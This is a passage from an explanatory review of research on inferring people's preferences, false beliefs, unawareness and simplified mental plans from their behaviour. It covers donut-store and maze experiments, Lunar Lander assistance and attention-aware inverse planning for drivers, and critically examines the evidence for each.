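Here $p(s)$ is the agent's belief about the state of the world, $U$ its utilities, and $\alpha$ the parameter of the noisy choice rule (called $\beta$ above). The number $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts later rewards. A reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, the agent prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, which counts for only \$55. But it prefers \$110 in 31 days, which counts for \$3.44, to \$100 in 30 days, which counts for \$3.23. When the 30th day arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the \$100.

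The type $Y$ specifies whether the agent discounts like this and, if so, whether it foresees the change of mind (*Sophisticated*) or not (*Naive*). The observer starts with a uniform prior over the possible values of each component and updates it with Bayes' rule.

In the donut case described earlier, a man went to one donut store (D2 in the model) although another branch (D1) was closer. He had set off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, so the temptation explanation is that he was a Naive agent who wanted the café until he got near the donuts.

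In the noodle case, an agent takes a long route to the café and passes a closed noodle shop. It could be a Sophisticated agent avoiding the donuts, or it could have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The route fits best with a strong liking for noodles if the agent was confident that the shop was open, but it gives no evidence of how much the agent likes noodles if the agent knew that the shop was closed.

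To compare the model with human explanations, Evans and colleagues translated each explanation into a condition on the agent.

| Explanation | Condition in the model |
|---|---|
| did not know D1 was open | $p(\text{D1 open}) < 0.15$ |
| wrongly thought the noodle shop was open | $p(\text{noodle shop open}) > 0.85$ |
| prefers D2 to D1 | $U(\text{D2}) > U(\text{D1})$ |
| gave in to temptation, or avoided it | $Y$ = Naive, or Sophisticated |

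They scored each explanation by how probable the route was among agents that met its condition, without accounting for how common such agents are. With uniform starting probabilities, about 15% of agents would count as not knowing about D1, while half would prefer D2. To find the most probable explanation, an observer would have to weight the scores by these proportions.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated ready-made explanations. They knew the agent was accurately informed and had already seen it choose the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation highest in the donut case and avoiding temptation highest in the noodle route. This shows that people recognise temptation, but the experiment excluded ignorance by design.

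In the second experiment, ignorance was a possible explanation. Participants, 31 for the donut case and 40 for the noodle case, wrote their own explanations without any information about the agent's knowledge or past choices. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations in each case, and false beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation. The agreement is encouraging, but one walk was not enough for either to identify a single explanation.

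In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once, and judged which it preferred. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report that a majority of participants, 54%, agreed with the model. But that is 27 people against 23, which is close to chance. The paper gives the margin as plus or minus 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, but 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of this size, and the 95% margin would be about 14. The result suggests that people don't just count choices, since most would then have said donuts, but it doesn't show that they prefer the model's answer.

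### False beliefs about how things work

The student and the donut buyer may be wrong about what is where. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do, as when a driver skids on an icy road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such mistakes by replacing the true transitions in the planning model with the ones the agent believes in:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{believed}}}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

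The value of an action is the reward the agent expects from it plus the discounted value $V$ of the state $s'$ the agent expects to reach. The program searches for the beliefs $T_{\text{believed}}$ under which the agent's actions would have been close to optimal.

Actions in a single task aren't enough to infer what an agent believes its actions will do. If the agent is trying to reach a target, anything it does makes sense if it believes every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with known rewards and require the same beliefs to explain the actions in all of them. A belief that explains every mistake in one task will usually fail in another. They also tried assuming that the agent had only mixed up the controls, so it could expect only outcomes that some action could really produce.

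The program can then use the beliefs it has learned to infer unknown rewards. In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of an agent with false beliefs. A program that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance, but much worse than one that had first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that an observer can't separate an agent's reward from its way of planning using behaviour alone.

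Reddy and colleagues also tested their program with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites was a separate task. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had been slower. It then replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player apparently expected. Players succeeded more often and crashed less, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

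This is good evidence that the help was useful, but weaker evidence that the program had found what the players believed. The help also made the spacecraft 30% slower on average, which might make the game easier for anyone. And Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real rules perfectly well but plan with simpler ones because the real ones take too much thought. The players' mistakes would then be closer to inattention than to ignorance. (Inverse construal, which tries to recover the simplified picture an agent planned with, is meant for such cases.)

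*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had already set out the task of jointly inferring an agent's reward, its beliefs about how the world works, and how the world really works. But according to Reddy and colleagues, its experiments assumed that the agent's beliefs were true. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) considers an expert whose environment has different rules from the program's. The expert isn't mistaken, but the difficulty is similar because the program isn't given the rules the expert planned with.

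Some programs infer people's mistaken beliefs in order to correct them. Reddy and colleagues mention earlier work by Rafferty and others, who inferred students' misunderstandings from how they played educational games and used these inferences to give personalized hints. This is the "inform" response from the canteen example, except that the program also has to work out what the student has misunderstood.

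### Being unsure and being unaware

In all these models, an ignorant agent still assigns a probability to the thing it doesn't know. Evans and colleagues' agent who "did not know" that D1 was open gives that possibility a probability below 0.15, so it could go and check. Someone who has never thought of a second branch has no reason to check. Schipper calls this kind of ignorance a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information.

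Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a person who has a house built without considering that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. Someone who was unsure about the regulations, rather than unaware that they might matter, could call the city or add a clause to the building contract.

Dekel and colleagues proved the result described earlier, that ordinary models leave no room for unawareness. They illustrate the problem with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. One night Watson hears neither. Holmes realises that nobody came, but Watson doesn't think about the missing sounds and still considers it possible that a man came, that a dog came or that nobody came.

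Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks a man might have broken in, in which case he would have heard the bark and known. This looks like unawareness of a human intruder. But in an ordinary model, an event is just the set of states in which it happens. Watson is unaware of the intruder only in the state where nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of the intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event in the model. Watson can consider the possibility that nobody came, and he knows that he isn't sure of it. The model therefore implies that he is aware of his own unawareness of the intruder, which is absurd.

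Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that every state in the model is a real possibility and that whether an agent knows a fact depends only on the states in which the fact is true. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes how widely the result applies. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary models may fail for one but can represent the other two.

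Economists have built richer models that avoid the contradiction. Schipper's survey describes one that gives the agent a list of the statements it is aware of, and another that starts from the questions the agent can ask. Schipper's own approach, developed with Heifetz and Meier, uses several sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. The agent's beliefs cover only one of these sets, and the agent assigns no probability, not even zero, to anything that set's vocabulary can't express.

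This difference can show up in choices. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, imagines someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose among three contracts, which differ only in the fine print. Under contract 1, the buyer pays for any lawsuit and gets 80 if there is one and 100 if not. Under contract 2, the seller pays and the buyer gets 100 either way. Under contract 3, the seller pays but receives compensation if there is no lawsuit, so the buyer gets 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without.

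| The buyer | Contract 1 or 2? | Contract 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|
| is unsure about the lawsuit | prefers 2 | prefers 2 |
| is certain it won't happen | doesn't mind | prefers 2 |
| is certain it will happen | prefers 2 | doesn't mind |
| is unaware of it | doesn't mind | doesn't mind |

A buyer who assigns zero probability to the lawsuit is willing to bet against it, and so rejects contract 3. An unaware buyer bets neither for nor against it, because payments that depend on the lawsuit do not affect that buyer's choice.

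A buyer who didn't care about a difference of 20 would also be indifferent among the contracts. But Schipper's test for unawareness requires the choices to stay the same whatever prizes depend on the lawsuit, and almost anyone aware of the lawsuit would respond to a large enough prize. The test can therefore distinguish unawareness from indifference to the stakes.

Its main practical difficulty is that offering the contracts may make the buyer think of the lawsuit. Schipper suggests that an observer could sometimes detect this from a cycle in the buyer's choices. The buyer might prefer $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, but then choose $h$ over $f$ because seeing $h$ brought a new possibility to mind. If asked again to choose between $f$ and $g$, the buyer should now choose $g$. The observer can infer from the cycle that the buyer had been unaware of something, but not what it was.

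The test also doesn't separate ignorance from inattention, because a buyer who has never heard of such lawsuits would make the same choices as one who overlooked a clause on page 90.

### When the agent knows more than the observer

Sometimes an agent ignores an option for a good reason that the observer can't see. Baker and colleagues' second experiment put 176 people in this position. An agent was looking for lunch among three food carts, A, B and C, whose locations the participants couldn't see. The participants knew that the agent preferred A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario, the agent looked at the north spot, went on until it could see the west spot, then returned to the north. Participants concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west but closed, and C was in the east.

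An observer who knew where the carts were but not that A was closed might have thought that the agent disliked its favourite food. The participants avoided this mistake because they had been told the agent's preferences. Their judgments correlated at 0.91 with the full model's predictions, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for MotionHeuristic and 0.46 for NoCost.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a simpler version of this inference, in which the agent knows everything about its surroundings. The program infers the goal and the starting state together, so it can learn about the world from the agent's behaviour, but it can't conclude that the agent was ignorant of anything.

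In real data, the observer often knows neither the preferences nor the missing facts. In a medical example from Benac and colleagues, treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. An ordinary program would infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. If the observer trusts the doctors, a better explanation is that they could see something the records don't contain.

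Benac and colleagues' method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to look nearly optimal. The program first infers a single reward function from the records. It then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest changes to the reward in each episode, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, that would explain the remaining decisions:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{so that the total mismatch with the recorded actions is at most } \zeta$$

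Here $z_n$ is the change for episode $n$, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the researchers will accept. The program estimates how much the missing facts matter, and for which kinds of situation, but it doesn't recover the facts themselves.

The researchers first tested the measure on simulated travellers who turned left or right for a reason hidden from the program. When there was one turn, the program's accuracy at the junction rose from 68% to nearly 100%, and the average size of the change was 1.2. With two turns, the average size was 1.1 when the same hidden fact decided both and 2.7 when a separate fact decided each. The measure therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions.

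In a simulation of cancer treatment, the estimate of what was missing rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition. In records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care, the estimate was 13.66 when the program was given only the time. It was only slightly lower, at 13.56, when the program was also given features that carried little information about the treatment, and it fell to 5.63 when the program was given everything in the records.

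With the full records, the changes also raised the share of treatment decisions the program matched from 63% to 89%. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the program fits the changes to those same decisions. With large enough changes, it could match any sequence of decisions.

The estimate also depends on the doctors making nearly optimal decisions. If a tired doctor overlooks a warning that is in the records, the program will treat the mistake as a sign that the records are missing something.

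## Why do people leave relevant things out of their plans?

A doctor who overlooks a warning in a patient's records has the information but plans without it. One explanation is that nobody can plan with everything in mind. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, turned this idea into a theory called *value-guided construal*. They compare a construal, or simplified mental representation, to a map. A cycling map and a road map of the same town both leave out most of what a satellite photograph shows, which makes them easier to use.

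### From a construal to its value

The theory starts from a list of the causes and effects in a task. In Ho and colleagues' example of a living room, one item on the list is that walking into the couch means hitting it, and another is that pulling the coffee table moves it. Each item $\phi_i$ assigns probabilities to what happens after an action. A construal $c$ is any subset of the list, and the agent predicts the results of its actions by multiplying the items in that subset. If the construal contains the couch and the table, for example, then

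$$P_c(\text{result} \mid \text{state, action}) \propto \phi_{\text{couch}}(\text{result} \mid \text{state, action}) \times \phi_{\text{table}}(\text{result} \mid \text{state, action})$$

The states, actions and utilities are the same as in the real task, so the agent simplifies only its expectations about what its actions will do, without changing what it wants.

Write $\pi_c$ for the best plan in this simplified world. Someone who has thought about the table but not the couch may drag the table backwards and stumble over the couch. The plan was a good one within the construal, but its utility $U(\pi_c)$ depends on how it turns out in the actual room. Subtracting a mental cost of 1 for each item in the construal gives the *value of representation*:

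$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Suppose three corridors of 6, 10 and 14 steps lead to a door. A cart blocks the shortest corridor four steps in, and a ladder blocks the longest. A walker who forgets the cart goes four steps in and four steps back, then takes the 10-step corridor, for a total of 18 steps.

| Construal includes | Planned corridor | Steps actually taken | Value of representation |
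|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 steps | 18 | −18 |
| the ladder | 6 steps | 18 | −19 |
| the cart | 10 steps | 10 | −11 |
| the cart and the ladder | 10 steps | 10 | −12 |

Leaving out the ladder does no harm, because the walker wouldn't choose the longest corridor anyway, but leaving out the cart adds eight steps to the walk. The best construal contains only the cart, although the best route never goes near it.

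The walker might still do well to leave out the cart, even though it is relevant, if thinking took more effort. Suppose the walker is on a difficult phone call, and keeping an object in mind takes as much effort as ten steps. Including the cart then gives −10 − 10 = −20, which is worse than the −18 for including nothing.

Ho and colleagues don't assume that people always find the best construal. They apply a noisy choice rule to construals:

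$$P(c) \propto \exp(\text{VOR}(c)/\alpha)$$

An obstacle's predicted share of attention is the total probability of the construals that contain it. The main predictions use $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes a construal that is one step worse than another about 22,000 times less likely. With so little noise and a penalty of only one step per obstacle, the model's construals almost always include the cart. The main prediction is that people will keep the cart in mind and leave out the ladder.

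### Mazes with nothing hidden

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes seen from above. Each maze had fixed walls in the centre and seven blue obstacles. These were all in plain view, so ignorance can't explain why a participant would plan without one of the obstacles. Indifference is also unlikely, because participants earned ten cents for reaching the goal in time and an obstacle in the way would stop anyone.

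After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles the model included. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The effect was nearly as large (0.12) when the obstacles vanished at the first move, which forced people to plan the whole route beforehand.

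But people might also remember an obstacle simply because they passed it. In the first experiment, distance from the path taken was a better predictor than value-guided construal. Removing distance from the statistical analysis worsened the fit by 1,080 points on a standard measure (AIC), compared with 499 for removing value-guided construal.

Ho and colleagues therefore designed four *critical mazes* with obstacles that, like the cart, mattered to the plan but were far from the best path. The obstacles again vanished at the first move. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to say which one had been in the maze. This time, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit to their accuracy by 112 points, while removing the obstacle's distance from the path worsened it by only 6.

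Two control groups took the same memory test without planning anything. One group looked at the mazes for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a planner's path. After the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, value-guided construal still helped predict what the planners remembered, so the planners' memories didn't come only from looking and moving.

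It is harder to exclude the possibility that people might imagine promising routes through the full maze and remember the obstacles on those routes, without selecting obstacles at all. Ho and colleagues included two planners of this kind among ten rival predictors. Value-guided construal was the most or second most important predictor on all nine of their measures. This is good evidence that usefulness affects attention, but not that people choose a construal before they start planning.

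In another version of the task, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse before moving, and they spent more time on the ones the model included. This version records attention during planning instead of relying on memory, but a person who never uncovers an obstacle doesn't know it is there.

Most of this evidence concerns sensible omissions, such as leaving out the ladder. People also leave out things that would have improved their plans, and later experiments found two reasons why people don't simply attend to what is useful.

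### Keeping a simplification too long

In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they think of the box only as a container, a mistake called *functional fixedness*. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Mark Ho points out that these people already know a box can be tacked to a wall and accept the answer once they hear it. They also want to solve the problem, so neither ignorance nor indifference explains why they ignore the box.

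Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, studied this kind of mistake using mazes made of notched blocks. At first the notches were no use, and people sensibly treated each block as solid. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people tended to keep ignoring them. Ho's essay compares this to walking around a building in a city. Treating the building as one obstacle usually makes sense, but someone used to doing this will miss the occasional useful way through.

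The researchers explain this by adding a second kind of mental effort, for switching from one way of simplifying to another. Suppose a notch saves three steps in each maze and thinking about it takes effort equivalent to one step, while switching takes effort equivalent to five steps, but only once. In a single maze, the net gain of two steps doesn't justify switching. Over ten such mazes, switching would gain 20 steps for the same five steps' worth of effort. A person who considers each maze separately never switches, and ends up 15 steps worse off.

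In two experiments with 377 and 294 adults, a model with both costs accounted for people's good and bad routes and their reaction times. If the explanation is right, two people with the same goal in the same maze may take different routes just because they practised on different mazes. An observer who sees only the last maze could wrongly conclude that they want different things.

A theory with adjustable parameters for mental effort could explain every omission by assuming that the thing took too much effort to think about. The researchers reduced this risk by registering both studies in advance and by testing the model on reaction times as well as routes. An observer outside the laboratory rarely has a separate measure of either kind of effort.

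### The spotlight of attention

People can also overlook a useful thing because of where it is. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people. Participants in the new experiment studied each maze for six seconds while keeping their eyes on the centre, then had to solve it after the obstacles disappeared. An eye tracker checked where they were looking.

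In all three datasets, people who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles farthest from it. This held even after the researchers accounted for how useful each obstacle was. Attention seems to work partly like a spotlight, which also lights up whatever is near its target.

The researchers added this to value-guided construal by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability of inclusion with those of the obstacles within three squares of it. Suppose a useful obstacle has a probability of 0.9 and two useless ones nearby have 0.1 each. With equal weights, the useful obstacle's probability falls to 0.37, so the person will probably leave it out, even though it still matters just as much to the plan.

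The spotlight model fitted people's reports better than the original in all three datasets. In the new experiment, though, the improvement came only from mazes with useful obstacles on both the left and the right. When most of the useful obstacles were on one side, the original model fitted better. People also solved these one-sided mazes faster and took more direct routes, but in three of the twelve they attended more to the wrong side on average.

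Individuals differed a great deal. Some showed almost no spillover from one obstacle to the next. Some favoured one side of the screen whether or not the maze called for it, and this tendency was very stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between one-sided and balanced mazes. Fitting the width of the spotlight to each person improved the predictions much further, but the researchers advise caution because they had few trials per person and couldn't estimate a width for seven of the 35. (Whether a person's attention also reflects what they care about is a separate question.)

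These departures from usefulness did little visible harm to performance. Participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with no more than nine extra moves, although nine is a generous allowance on a grid eleven squares wide. They were actually faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the original model's predictions. The researchers suspect this is because one-sided layouts affect both awareness and speed. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what people notice than about what makes them plan badly.

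### What the reviewers objected to

One of eLife's three reviewers of da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' study objected, in comments published with the paper, that it relied on people's own reports of awareness and didn't show any effect on how well they planned. The researchers responded by adding the results on speed and routes. They also showed that in Ho and colleagues' data, awareness reports correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the memory test and at 0.76 with how often people uncovered an obstacle with the mouse.

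Another reviewer asked whether the effects of one-sided layouts might come from memory instead of attention. The high correlation with the memory test can't answer this, because both measures depend on memory. The correlation with mouse movements is better evidence because people made those movements while planning, but it comes from different mazes and doesn't directly test the effect of one-sided layouts. The researchers accept that their method inherently involves memory.

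The reviewers also questioned the spotlight. One suggested that attention might spread gradually along the route as people trace it in their minds. The researchers replied that they were studying how people represent the maze, not how they follow a path through it, and that people often noticed obstacles far from their route, but they conceded that they couldn't rule out that people also trace the route. Another reviewer wanted a more principled way to choose the three-square width, which the researchers had based on the typical distance to an obstacle's second-nearest neighbour. Another complaint was that viewing a grid from above, with the eyes fixed on the centre, is unlike real navigation.

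All three reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper. The journal's editors called the evidence convincing but wrote that the treatment of attention "could be refined".

The spotlight model first works out the ideal construal, meaning the perfect simplification, and then blurs it. People presumably don't do this, and a reviewer called it "psychologically implausible". The revision left that criticism largely unresolved.

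The original theory has a similar difficulty. To find the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program makes a plan for each of the 128 possible subsets of obstacles and tests every plan in the real maze. A person who did this would have to think about every obstacle many times to decide which ones to ignore. Ho and colleagues say they don't mean the procedure to describe what happens in people's heads.

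Chen and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a more plausible process. Their simulated planner starts imagining a route straight away and adds objects as it goes, looking around quickly for those likely to matter in the next few steps. On average it represents fewer objects than models that choose a construal in advance, and it plans just as well. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues speculate that the spotlight might roughly filter what a person considers before this process begins.

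If people plan in this way, they can miss something useful because no route they imagined came close enough to bring it to mind. A literal reading of value-guided construal would instead imply that they judged it too much trouble to think about.

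## How do models infer that an agent left something out of its plan?

An observer who knows that people plan with simplified pictures can try to work out which picture a particular person used, which is called *inverse construal*. Rane and colleagues introduce it with the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast food place, where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings, and the only way in is through one that happens to be unlocked. Alice treats every building as a solid block, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who assumes that she considered the route through the unlocked building will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food.

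### Inferring the picture and the preference together

Rane and colleagues' observer considers pairings of a reward function with a construal. Write $\zeta$ for the path the agent took, $R$ for its rewards and $\tilde{T}$ for what it expects its actions to do, given its simplified picture. Then

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T}) \times P(R, \tilde{T})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a pairing explains the path. To calculate it, the observer makes a plan for an agent that has those rewards and believes the simplified world is the real one, then multiplies the probabilities that this plan gives to the steps the observed agent took. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does the same but always uses the true transitions.

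Reddy and colleagues used several tasks with known rewards to narrow down what an agent might believe. Rane and colleagues instead allow only two construals. The agent either knows how to use the passages or assumes every building is a solid block.

Suppose Alice buys coffee in three neighbourhoods, each with a bakery and a fast-food restaurant. In one, she can reach both by street, and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, buildings enclose the bakery, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Assume that when both places seem within reach, she picks the one she prefers nine times out of ten, and that when only one does, she always goes there. The observer starts by giving all four combinations the same probability.

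| Alice | Probability of her three choices | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| prefers the bakery, sees the passages | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.01 |
| prefers fast food, sees the passages | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.07 |
| prefers the bakery, misses the passages | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.83 |
| prefers fast food, misses the passages | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.09 |

This observer is 83% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. An observer who considers only the first two rows is 90% sure that she prefers fast food.

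Most of the evidence that Alice prefers the bakery comes from the neighbourhood with the open bakery. Without it, the first observer would put the probability that she prefers the bakery at only 36%. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one person in twenty misses passages like these, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery is 40% even after all three visits.

Rane and colleagues ran this kind of inference on simulated walkers, including the one described earlier that didn't recognise light blue notches in dark blue blocks as shortcuts. Its behaviour misled the program that inferred only rewards, but the program that inferred rewards and construals together correctly inferred that the walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one. When the walkers did use the notches, the two programs performed equally well, so allowing for a simplified picture didn't reduce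 accuracy.

### A test with 100 people

The researchers then showed 100 people replays of four walkers, one for each combination of preference and construal. Participants said whether each walker had realised it could walk through notches, and whether it preferred the pink goal. In the hard case, where the walker preferred pink but hadn't noticed the notches, 70% got the preference right. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% did.

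Across the four cases, people's judgments about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and at 0.76 with the reward-only program's. These figures mean little, because four points can produce a high correlation by chance, and the gap between the two could easily be due to chance as well.

The hard case is better evidence. Most people chose pink there, while the reward-only program confidently chose yellow. When another walker missed the notches but preferred yellow, only 2% of participants said pink, although both walkers took similar routes in the enclosed mazes. Participants must therefore have used the maze in which both goals were open, rather than just guessing that anyone who misses the notches wants the goal behind them.

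The participants had a good deal of help from the instructions, though. According to Rane and colleagues' appendix, they were told that notches can be hard to see, that people might not be paying attention to them, and that each person always picks their preferred goal if they think they can get to it. This is almost exactly the joint program's model of the walker, and it rules out other explanations, such as a walker who likes pink but isn't willing to walk that far. The experiment shows that most people can reason with a construal once somebody has pointed out the possibility, but not that they would think of it themselves. Even with the hint, 30% got the hard case wrong.

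### What the performance bound covers

Rane and colleagues also argue from theory that ignoring construals is risky. They rely on the bound given earlier, which came to 180 for a largest reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and a mismatch of 2, far more than any possible loss. They call the bound tight. The source of the bound, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, supports this with an example in which the loss is

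$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \text{mismatch}$$

which comes to 18 with the same numbers. The example does show that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch. It doesn't show that the loss can grow as fast as the bound when $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In that example, an expert heads for a good place, worth 1 at every step, but sometimes slips into a bad one, worth −1 at every step, and can't get out. The program that learns from the expert works in a world where nobody slips, and it treats the expert's arrival in the bad place as intended. If the expert slips every time, the program goes straight to the bad place.

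This expert's world actually differs from the program's, whereas Alice lives in the same city as her observer and only pictures it differently. The distinction hardly matters for Alice, because a route that keeps to the streets works out just as she planned. It matters more for a driver who forgets about ice, because the record of the trip will include skids the driver never planned.

The bound also limits how much worse the program would *perform*, which is different from how wrong it is about the rewards. A program can badly misjudge how much Alice likes a third café and still bring her the right coffee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a very mild mistake in the assumed model of behaviour can make the inferred reward very wrong. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it can't show that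 ignoring construals does any harm, and the evidence for that comes from the simulated walkers.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a remedy that doesn't require inferring how anyone pictures the situation. The program plans as if there were a fixed probability at each step that an opponent would take over and make the worst possible move. In the example with the slipping expert, this removes the loss if the probability is half the mismatch. In other tests, the cautious program did better than the ordinary one when the mismatch was large but sometimes slightly worse when it was small. This protection is useful for a robot, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether Alice had noticed the passage.

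### Estimating a driver's habits of attention

Two construals are enough for a maze with notches, but a street contains many objects, and a driver could leave out any combination of them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore estimate a driver's general habits of attention instead of what the driver missed on one occasion, a method they call *attention-aware inverse planning*.

They start from value-guided construal and add a bias. The probability that a driver in situation $s$ forms construal $C$ is

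$$P(C \mid s, \lambda) \propto \exp\big(\text{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)\big)$$

VOR is the value of representation, as before. The bias $H_\lambda$ is a weighted count of the objects in the construal:

$$H_\lambda = \lambda_{\text{ice}} \times (\text{ice patches}) + \lambda_{\text{cone}} \times (\text{cones}) + \lambda_{\text{parked}} \times (\text{parked cars})$$

A positive weight means the driver tends to notice that kind of object whether or not it is useful, and a negative weight means the driver tends to overlook it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a high weight for ice, while someone from southern California might have a low or negative one.

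The observer sees the trip but not the construal, so the program adds up the possibilities:

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(C \mid s_1, \lambda) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_1$ is the situation at the start, and $\pi_C$ is the best policy under construal $C$. The formula assumes the driver keeps the same construal for the whole trip. Suppose drivers who have an ice patch in mind cross it 5% of the time, and those who don't cross it 90% of the time. If one driver's biases give an 80% chance of leaving the ice out, that driver crosses it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. For a driver with a 10% chance of leaving it out, the probability is 0.135. A single crossing is therefore about five times as likely under the first set of biases. The program searches for the weights that make all the recorded trips together as likely as possible.

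Banerjee and colleagues tested this in their toy driving task. Besides the rewards described earlier, a straight move of one or two squares subtracts 1 from the driver's reward, a diagonal move subtracts 2, and hitting a cone subtracts 10. In one scene with two ice patches, a driver with an ice weight of −10 goes over the first patch but avoids the second. A driver with a weight of −100 goes over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

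The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, drawing each weight at random between −50 and 50, and recorded five trips by each driver in each of 25 scenes. The program recovered the weights for ice and cones well. It was less accurate for parked cars, although hitting one is the worst outcome for a driver in this world.

### Why biases about dangerous objects are hard to see

The reason is that the danger itself makes drivers pay attention. Suppose an object stands in the driver's lane, and steering around it costs 3 more than driving straight on. If the object is a cone, noticing it saves 10 − 3 = 7, or 6 after subtracting 1 for the mental cost. If it is a parked car, the driver who fails to notice it loses 100 in the crash and also the 100 for reaching the goal. Noticing it is worth 200 − 3 − 1 = 196. The formula then gives these chances that the driver has the object in mind:

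| Bias weight | Cone in the lane | Parked car in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| −10 | 2% | 100% |
| −50 | 0% | 100% |

A driver with a strong tendency to overlook parked cars still notices this one, because a weight of −50 is small compared with 196. The driver therefore behaves the same way at every weight in the range the researchers used, and the program can't infer the weight from that behaviour. A parked car well away from the lane doesn't help either, because the bias affects whether the driver thinks about the car but not which route the driver takes.

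Cones are more informative because the stakes are about the same size as the bias. Even so, an observer can tell from one cone only whether the weight is above or below about −6. Observing many scenes helps because this threshold depends on how bad it is to hit the cone and how hard it is to avoid it.

The poor estimates for parked cars do little harm to predictions of what a driver will do in similar scenes, because a bias that never changes the driver's route can be ignored. They matter more for judging whether someone is a safe driver. Under this formula, a driver with a weight of −190 would have the same spotless record as one with no bias. But if noticing parked cars were slightly less beneficial, or took slightly more mental effort, the driver with the bias would crash.

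### Why a taste for ice doesn't explain the driving

An observer might try to explain drivers' behavior without construals by assuming they have an unusual reward. If a driver keeps crossing ice, for example, the observer might infer that the driver enjoys it. That reward would describe the driver incorrectly but might still predict the driving.

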